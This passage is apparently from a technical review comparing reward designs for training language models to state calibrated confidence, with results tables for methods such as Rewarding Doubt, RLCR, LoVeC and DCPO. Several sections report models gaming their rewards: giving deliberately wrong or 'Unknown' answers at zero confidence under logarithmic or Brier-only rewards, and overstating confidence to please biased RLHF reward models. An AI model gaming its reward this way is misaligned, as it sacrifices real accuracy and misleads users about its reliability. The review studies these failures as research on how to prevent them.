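A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns −0.001, almost the maximum, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success earns −0.61 on average. If the reward also trained the answer, the model could score higher by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) connects this danger, which the next section covers, with lost accuracy on harder questions. Freezing the answer removes the incentive, because the model can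 increase its reward only by stating a more accurate confidence.

Rewarding only the stated confidence does not strictly guarantee that accuracy stays the same. The same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so updating them to improve the confidence could also change later answers. In practice, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 63.1% of trivia questions correctly both before and after training, and the accuracy of four other models changed by less than two percentage points.

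### Results on trivia questions

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained the model with LoRA on questions from TriviaQA, in a run that took seven days on one graphics card. The table compares the result with other methods on the same dataset:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63% |
| Stated number after step-by-step reasoning | 0.307 | 0.638 | 63% |
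| Five guesses with a probability for each | 0.161 | 0.667 | 60% |
| Token probabilities | 0.316 | 0.780 | 60% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63% |
| LACIE (figures from its own paper) | 0.12 | 0.72 | – |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above. After training, it used a much wider range, including low values. Its stated confidence also ranked answers better than agreement among ten samples did, and required far less computation per question.

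The LACIE row should not be ranked with the others. Bani-Harouni and colleagues copied it from the LACIE paper, where the score comes from the simulated listener and is not a number the model states. The gap between 0.72 and 0.86 is therefore weak evidence of which training method works better.

The probe is Azaria and Mitchell's small network, trained on layer 24 hidden states from the model's own graded answers. Its ECE is about the same as Rewarding Doubt's, with overlapping margins of error, but its AUROC is clearly lower. However, the two methods judged partly different answers, because the prompt used for the probe did not ask for confidence. The table also lacks a fine-tuned judge like Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA + Prompt, which ranked answers much better than a frozen probe in their tests. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of Rewarding Doubt's lead comes from reinforcement learning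 and how much from adjusting the model's weights at all.

### Other models and unfamiliar questions

The near tie in calibration did not hold on every model:

| Model | Untrained: ECE / AUROC | Probe: ECE / AUROC | Rewarding Doubt: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 / 0.677 | 0.015 / 0.850 | 0.026 / 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.533 / 0.598 | 0.019 / 0.798 | 0.148 / 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 / 0.582 | 0.099 / 0.874 | 0.130 / 0.893 |
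| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 / 0.562 | 0.030 / 0.869 | 0.092 / 0.865 |

The probe had the lower ECE on all four models, by a wide margin on Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma. Rewarding Doubt ranked answers better on three models, and the two were level on Gemma. The ranking result for Qwen2.5 3B should be treated with caution because the model got 42% of questions right with Rewarding Doubt's prompt but only 25% with the probe's prompt.

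The proof that stating confidence honestly earns the highest reward describes the best possible outcome of training. A real run can end well short of that, as the ECE of 0.148 shows. Because the model uses only eleven confidence values, the remaining error is fairly easy to correct by rescaling them using held-out questions.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the trivia-trained model on multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 without training to 0.115, and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after). The probe transferred worse, with an AUROC of 0.551 on MedQA and 0.537 on CommonsenseQA, where its ECE reached 0.482. Training the model itself therefore produced confidence scores that better separated right from wrong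 answers on new datasets, though an AUROC of about 0.65 is well below the 0.859 on trivia.

In another experiment, the model answered questions from the QAMPARI dataset, which have several correct answers each. It listed every answer it knew and stated its confidence in each as a number. About a quarter of its answers were right. Training on this task lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. A second table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same set-up, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

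### SaySelf: confidence with a reason

*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied a proper scoring rule to stated confidence a year before *Rewarding Doubt*. Its model also writes a short explanation of what it is unsure about, such as which of two facts it can't recall reliably. It learns to write these explanations in a supervised stage before any reinforcement learning.

To build the supervised data, the model answers each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions 100 times. A program groups responses with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. If a group's answer is correct, its share of the 100 responses becomes the target confidence, so a correct answer that appeared 40 times gets a 4 out of 10. GPT-4 then compares the responses from different groups and explains their disagreements in a first-person summary. The model learns to produce the answer, that explanation and the confidence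 together.

Xu and colleagues dropped every question that the model never answered correctly, to avoid teaching it errors. Every answer in the supervised data is therefore right, even those with a confidence target of 1 out of 10. The data never pairs a wrong answer with low confidence, although doubt matters most when the answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues note that supervised training tends to produce uniform confidence scores, too low for right answers and too high for wrong ones.

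The reinforcement learning stage is meant to correct this. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R = 1 - 2(z-q)^2$$

SaySelf's reward is the Brier score rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with higher values being better. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.98 and a wrong one earns −0.62. As with the logarithmic score, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the model's probability of being right, but the penalty can't go below −1. SaySelf apparently applies the reward to the whole output, including the answer, so it lacks the protection that Rewarding Doubt gets from freezing the answer.

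Xu and colleagues report lower calibration error with no loss of accuracy, but their "ECE" is the average distance between $z$ and $q$ for individual answers, without the usual bins. As the first section showed, a plain distance favours exaggeration, so a low value on this measure is weak evidence of calibration. The figures also can't be compared with ECE from other papers.

### Why ordinary reward models favour high confidence

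The overconfidence that these methods try to remove comes partly from RLHF, an earlier stage of training. In RLHF, a reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined how stating a confidence level in a response affects the reward model's score.

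One experiment added a random confidence score to each response in RewardBench, a test set of paired responses in which one is better. Reward models consistently preferred a response with a high score (7 to 10) to the identical response with a low one (0 to 3), whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response in a pair had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models picked the worse response far more often than before the scores were added. A language model trained with such reward models can therefore increase its reward by sounding sure. Consistent with this, two chat models stated mostly high confidence after training on human preferences, having used a broader range before.

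Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which needs graded answers. PPO-M corrects the reward model. It fine-tunes it on responses with random numbers attached, so that the better response in a pair scores higher with high confidence and the worse one scores higher with low confidence. PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the response, gets a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

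$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(q - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 ends up with 1.9 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and with 1.1 if it states 0.1. The order reverses for a response that scores 0.5, which ends up with 0.1 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and with 0.9 if it states 0.1.

The adjustment pushes confidence in the right direction, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $q$, so the best policy is to state 1 whenever a response is likely to beat the average and 0 otherwise. PPO-M has a similar limit, because its reward model is trained to favor a high number for a good response but not to distinguish whether that number should be a 7 or a 10. Both methods also tie confidence to the reward model's score for a response rather than to whether the response is correct.

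The results fit this analysis. The table shows Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, without step-by-step reasoning. In the second row, the training prompts ask for confidence but the reward model is the ordinary, biased one:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
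| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

The clearest evidence of harm is in the second row, where the biased reward model raised the ECE and left the stated confidence barely able to rank right answers above wrong ones. PPO-M and PPO-C brought the average confidence closer to the accuracy but ranked answers no better than standard PPO did. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, again without step-by-step reasoning, the model got about 10% right and the ECE of PPO-C was still 0.80.

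Bani-Harouni and colleagues later tested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA. The methods' ECE (0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C) was close to the untrained model's, and their AUROC (0.527 and 0.544) was lower than the untrained model's. This is a hard test for them because neither trains on whether answers are factually correct. They are better seen as ways to stop RLHF from adding overconfidence than as substitutes for training on correctness.

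### A score for every sentence: LoVeC

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) extends this kind of reward to long answers. It trains a model to end each sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10, whereas Band and colleagues had the model express doubt in the prose itself. Software can read a separate number more easily, and a developer can hide it or delete every sentence whose confidence is below some threshold.

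Training starts with a supervised pass that teaches the format. After that, one version uses GRPO. The model writes several answers to a request for information on some subject, with a number after each sentence. A frozen copy of the model, which has search results to check against, grades each sentence from 0 to 10. With grades $f_i$ and stated confidences $c_i$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the main reward for an answer with $n$ sentences is

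$$R = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \frac{f_i\log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right]$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ are constants that set the scale. This is Rewarding Doubt's logarithmic score, averaged over sentences and extended to partial grades. The published code then raises the size of the reward to the power 1.5 to exaggerate differences between answers. Strictly speaking, the reward is then no longer proper. With a true chance of 0.7 the best number becomes about 0.72, which hardly matters on an eleven-step scale.

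Because the grader gives partial grades, a reader who takes the stated confidence as the probability that a sentence is correct will sometimes misread it. In Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the grader, a sentence with the right year for Einstein's Nobel Prize but the wrong reason for it gets a 6. A confidence of 6 can therefore mean that the sentence is certain to be 60% accurate, or that it has a 60% chance of being entirely right. The reward treats both cases alike because it depends on the average grade.

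The other version uses DPO. The model writes an answer, and GPT-4o grades each sentence against the evidence. The preferred text states each sentence's grade as its confidence, and the dispreferred text replaces the grades with other numbers chosen at random. Since the sentences are identical, the model learns only which numbers to state. However, this method treats a number one step from the grade as just as wrong as a number ten steps away.

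Zhang and colleagues used two tests. In free-form tagging, the model writes its own answer and confidence scores, as it would in use. In iterative tagging, every method assigns confidence to the same fixed text, one sentence at a time, so differences in writing can't affect the comparison. The next table gives the iterative tagging results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training data came from WildHallu, which covers subjects that people had asked chatbots about. The other two datasets were new to the model. ECE is adapted here to allow partial grades. The second number is the rank correlation between confidence and grade, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation.

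| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.060 / 0.091 | 0.241 / 0.012 | 0.237 / 0.049 |
| LUQ (repeated sampling) | 0.215 / 0.568 | 0.295 / 0.638 | 0.232 / 0.625 |
| Supervised training only | 0.152 / 0.511 | 0.258 / 0.560 | 0.259 / 0.527 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.025 / 0.570 | 0.042 / 0.647 | 0.062 / 0.628 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.050 / 0.604 | 0.073 / 0.656 | 0.017 / 0.631 |

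LUQ, the strongest earlier method, samples several more answers and scores each sentence by how well they agree with it. LoVeC ranks sentences only slightly better than LUQ. It also has a much lower ECE, but that difference is less meaningful because LUQ's agreement score is not a probability and could be rescaled using some graded sentences. LoVeC's more practical advantage is speed, as its free-form tagging took about a twentieth of the time. Averaging the two scores raised the rank correlation by about five points, so using both may be worthwhile when there is enough compute for the extra samples.

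The untrained model's confidence scores hardly distinguish true sentences from false ones on WildHallu, even though its ECE there is lower than the 0.082 that the GRPO version scored in free-form tagging.

Reinforcement learning clearly beat further supervised training on GPT-4o's grades. Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable token. If most sentences of a certain kind deserve a 10 and a few deserve a 2, a supervised model states 10, while the reward is higher for a number closer to the average. But a supervised version that penalised numerical distance did even worse, with an ECE of 0.198. The GRPO and supervised models also ranked the less probable numbers differently. After a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model ranked 10 first, then 9, 8 and so on down to 0. The supervised model also ranked 10 first, but it ranked 0 second.

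The form of the reward also affected calibration. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on WildHallu, ECE was 0.025 with a logarithmic reward, 0.087 with a squared reward and 0.108 with a plain distance reward. They attribute the logarithmic reward's success to the fact that it is a proper scoring rule. That can explain why it beat the plain distance reward, but not why it beat the squared reward, which is also proper. The logarithmic reward's harsher penalty for confident errors is a more likely cause.

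Unlike Rewarding Doubt, the GRPO version trains the sentences as well as the numbers, so a model could learn to write easy falsehoods and give them a confidence of 0. A small bonus for accuracy discourages this, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of the behavior. On WildHallu, answers stayed at about 130 words and their average grade went from 0.72 to 0.73, so LoVeC flags errors but does not remove them. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) also tries to make long answers more factual, through better-calibrated reasoning.

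The flags were useful in one sample answer but failed in another. In a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, the DPO model gave a 2 to its false claim that antibiotics treat an underlying infection, and between 7 and 9 to the accurate sentences. In a paragraph about *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, it gave an 8 to the false claim that a court-appointed panel of scientists now evaluates expert evidence. The last sentence of the same answer, which the model gave a 10, contradicts that claim by correctly assigning the role to the trial judge.

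LoVeC's ability to state its confidence carries over only partly to short answers. On TriviaQA, its DPO version had an AUROC of 0.712 and an ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.859 and 0.022 for Rewarding Doubt. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as close, which understates the gap in AUROC. LoVeC had trained on about 5,600 examples from a different task, while Rewarding Doubt had trained on 174,000 from TriviaQA itself, so the comparison doesn't show which reward design is better.

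## Rewarding the answer and its confidence together

Rewarding Doubt keeps the answer fixed, so it can't make a model better at its task. Developers who train reasoning models also want better answers, which they usually get from reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. This method gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer the model could produce reliably, and it penalizes a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence no more than one stated with 10%.

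Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B during this kind of training on mathematics problems. Its average confidence, apparently measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The ECE of the confidence it stated in text fell from 0.435 to 0.372, probably because accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. But AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

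### The RLCR reward

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani and colleagues, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

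Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. The correctness part earns $p$ on average, and the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as the first section showed. The average reward is therefore

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, a calibrated model gets the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

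The second property is the harder one to secure, because a model can always get its confidence exactly right by giving an absurd answer and stating 0. That earns 0 under each of the rewards below. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt with calibrated confidence:

| Reward | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (correctness and Brier score) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
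| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

With RLCR, an honest attempt always earns more reward on average than a deliberately wrong answer. With the Brier score alone, the deliberately wrong answer earns more unless the attempt is certain to succeed. Adding a correctness reward to the logarithmic score helps with easy questions, but the deliberately wrong answer still earns more when the chance of success is below about 65%.

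RLCR gives a model little reward for improving on questions it nearly always fails. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 in correctness-only training. This weak incentive may explain some of the lost accuracy that later papers report on difficult problems.

### Why the penalty must be bounded

Damani and colleagues' proof covers any proper scoring rule. Let $\lambda$ be the reward for a right answer, and let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the penalties for stating $q$ when the answer is right and wrong. A calibrated answer then earns, on average,

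$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

The slope of this curve is

$$W'(p) = \lambda - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big]$$

The change in the stated number drops out because $q = p$ is already the best choice. Better answers always earn more only if the slope is never negative, so the bracket must never exceed $\lambda$. With the Brier score, the bracket is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. With the logarithmic score, the bracket is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough.

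*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to rewards whose correctness bonus depends on the stated confidence. The result gives a simple check for any proper reward, which is that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to 0. RLCR just passes, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty counts double, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, so the reward fails.

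Models can learn to exploit flawed rewards. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was perfect. When trained with the Brier score, it made real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than RLCR.

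Tan and colleagues found the same kind of cheating on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, so that questions are harder when a relevant paragraph is missing. The table shows accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
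| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, scaled down | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The relative loss was largest on hard questions, where giving up increases the model's reward most. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but did little damage on the original HotpotQA. Testing a reward only on easy questions therefore can't show that it is safe.

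The last row shows that the logarithmic score is usable with some care. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, so a deliberate error at zero confidence increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is below about 1 in 75. Requiring a stated confidence of at least 1 in 203 would remove the remaining incentive to make deliberate errors.

### Results on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An extra reward for following this format has the same weight as the calibration reward.

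They compared RLCR with correctness-only training (RLVR) and with several ways of adding confidence scores to the RLVR model. Two of these used a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. One classifier minimised cross-entropy and the other squared error. A third method used a linear probe on the final layer. In each cell, the first figure is for HotpotQA. The second is the average over six datasets that the models had not trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

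| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| RLVR, cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| RLVR, squared-error classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.09 / 0.33 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
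| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, its lead over the classifiers is small, and the margins of error for their Brier scores overlap. Its main advantage there is practical, because the classifiers require training and running a second 7-billion-parameter model. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR ranked answers clearly better. The probe is a weak baseline because, like Kapoor and colleagues' probe, it uses only the final layer.

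Damani and colleagues also trained the RLVR model on the Brier score alone. When this reward applied to the whole output, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Restricting the training to the analysis and the confidence, much as Rewarding Doubt does, kept accuracy at 62.0%. The ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Learning the answer and the confidence together may have helped RLCR, though the RLVR model may also have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied.

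Another alternative reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one half. When Damani and colleagues then had the model trained this way answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31.

The size of the gain depends on the model. RLCR reduced the HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B, and the AUROC was 0.58 on both.

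### Mathematics, written analysis and unfamiliar tasks

RLCR compared less favourably with the classifiers in mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error. Averaged over three test sets, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7%, an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.10. RLVR had an accuracy of 72.9%, and the classifiers had the same ECE as RLCR but a higher AUROC of 0.78.

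RLCR caught up after a short supervised stage. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 solutions, then fine-tuned their own model on them. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 and cut the ECE to 0.08, but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model not to insert numbers when the question is not about mathematics, raised accuracy to 49.8%.

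To find out how much the written analysis contributes, Damani and colleagues removed it from the RLCR model's output and added it to the RLVR model's:

| Version | Tokens per answer | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward matters much more than the analysis. A developer who needs short outputs can drop the analysis and keep most of the benefit. The table may understate how much is kept, because this model was trained with the analysis, which was removed only at test time. The analysis does contain some information, since small classifiers predicted correctness better when it was included in their input, but a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well from the solution alone.

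An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and it includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, RLCR got 12.1% right and had an ECE of 0.34, so it was mostly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91.3% right and had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been mostly underconfident. Its average confidence was therefore roughly 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, which differ far less than its accuracy on the two sets. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would improve calibration on SimpleQA but worsen it on CommonsenseQA.

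One SimpleQA question asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The RLCR model made up a name, described it as not well known in the field, and stated 25% confidence. The RLVR model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's stated confidences can also be inconsistent with each other. When it gives several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. The sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks.

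### Rewards for different tolerances of error

A confidence score is useful because users can set different thresholds for accepting an answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a reward from this use. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its probability $p$ of being right is at least $t$. A suitable scoring scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than declining only when $p$ is above $t$.

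Their first attempt put the threshold in the prompt and varied it during training. It failed. The model's refusals hardly responded to the threshold, and it declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. In the second attempt, the model always answers and states a confidence $q$, and the training program works out what each possible user would have done with that answer. After rescaling to keep the scores between −1 and 1, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally, is

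$$R = 2qz - q^2 = z - (q-z)^2$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward, so the reward measures how well the stated confidence serves users with every possible tolerance of error. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 leads to a clipped logarithmic score that also passes the check for deliberate errors.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when users filter by confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. If the logarithm is natural, filtering multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. The BeyondAIME result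 is more impressive, because a model that is usually wrong can achieve a similar calibration error by always stating low confidence.

PPO's critic can also provide a confidence score without any extra text. The critic is a second network trained to predict the reward a response will get. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the chance that the response is correct. This estimate proved a strong baseline.

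Tan and colleagues consider whether a reward discourages overstated or understated confidence more. The RLCR reward penalizes both equally. If the true chance of being right is 0.5, stating either 0.7 or 0.3 lowers the average reward by 0.04. One of their alternatives gives the stated confidence $q$ for a right answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Its average is also highest when $q$ equals the true chance, but stating 0.7 lowers it by 0.055 and stating 0.3 by only 0.032, so a model that can't learn the exact number does better to err on the low side.

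In most of their tests on three small models, the rewards shifted average confidence in the expected direction, but this shift can lower accuracy. On DeepMath's easiest problems, the alternative just described reached 33% accuracy, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for correctness-only training.

### Protecting accuracy

Several papers report that RLCR costs more accuracy than Damani and colleagues found. C3RL (correctness and confidence calibration reinforcement learning), which Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling with Confidence*, responds with a reward in three parts:

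- Correctness: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Calibration: a bonus $\beta$ if the answer is right and the stated confidence is above 5 out of 10, or if it is wrong and the confidence is 5 or below. Otherwise the model loses $\beta$.
- Reference accuracy: before training, the model answers each question ten times. It later earns a bonus for solving a question it had always failed, and pays a penalty for failing one it had always solved.

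A model can't increase its reward by deliberately answering wrong as long as $\beta$ is below 0.5. However, the calibration part of the reward depends only on which side of 5 the stated confidence falls. Whether a model is 60% or 99% sure, it gets the same reward for stating 6 as for stating 10, so the reward doesn't directly encourage any finer calibration.

The table shows averages over three sets of text questions. The SaySelf row uses the Brier score alone:

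| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.9% | 0.554 | 0.337 | 43.9% | 0.569 | 0.276 |
| RLVR | 65.3% | 0.550 | 0.300 | 48.9% | 0.549 | 0.380 |
| SaySelf | 56.6% | 0.761 | 0.117 | 23.3% | 0.667 | 0.081 |
| RLCR | 64.4% | 0.674 | 0.163 | 46.7% | 0.709 | 0.112 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.696 | 0.107 | 50.1% | 0.691 | 0.159 |

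C3RL was better calibrated than RLCR on Qwen at the same accuracy. On Llama it was more accurate but less well calibrated, so the choice there depends on which matters more to the developer. Llama lost nearly half of its original accuracy with SaySelf, another example of what happens without a correctness reward.

Yang and colleagues then used the confidence to save computation. The usual way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most common one. Yang and colleagues instead stopped sampling as soon as one answer had much more total confidence than any other. On text questions outside the training data, this method needed about 5 samples to match the accuracy of ordinary voting with 64. An existing method that stops early by counting votes needed about 13.

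Ma and colleagues trace the lost accuracy to the training updates. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by writing fewer solutions that end with high stated confidence. If those solutions are also right more often, accuracy falls too. Their proof assumes each solution's confidence is fixed, although a model can also learn to state lower confidence after the same reasoning. The proof therefore describes a conflict that may arise during training and doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which concerns the best possible outcome.

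DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the words that state the confidence only for calibration. The target for the confidence is a mixture of this solution's grade (right or wrong) and the share of right solutions in the group of eight that the model wrote for the same problem. The group's share is a less noisy guide to the model's chance of success than a single grade.

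Suppose five of the eight solutions are right, a share of 0.625. With equal weights, the target is 0.81 for a right solution and 0.31 for a wrong one. The reward is based on the absolute distance from the target, which causes the same problem as in the first section. A model that gives a particular solution a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 0.81. DCPO therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, even if it does well in tests.

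On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. RLCR averaged 56.5% and 0.139, so nearly all of DCPO's advantage was in accuracy. The gap was largest on AIME 2024, a school competition with only 30 problems, where DCPO solved 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%. Both solved 90.2% of the 500 problems in MATH-500. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, RLCR again lost accuracy, solving 26.7% compared with 32.0% for correctness-only training, while DCPO stayed close at 31.4%.

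Without separate credit for the answer and the confidence, DCPO's ECE doubled to 0.258 and its accuracy fell to 57.3%. Ma and colleagues conclude that separate credit is essential. But RLCR applies one reward to the whole output and still had an ECE of 0.139, so separate credit may matter mainly for DCPO's choice of target and distance.

### Confidence before the answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, also give separate credit to the answer and the confidence, but their model states its confidence first. Their method, CoCA (co-optimised confidence and answers), penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the share of right answers in the group. CoCA produces the confidence after about 10 tokens, while RLCR needs about 840 on mathematics problems because the solution comes first. With CoCA, software can therefore send a hard question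 to a stronger model before the first model generates a solution.

The early number is a forecast about the question, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), so it can't reflect mistakes in the solution that follows. That probably explains the results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on mathematics only. On mathematics problems, CoCA had an AUROC of 0.73 and RLCR had 0.85. On programming and factual questions, CoCA was slightly ahead, scoring 0.74 and 0.70 respectively, while RLCR scored 0.67 on both.

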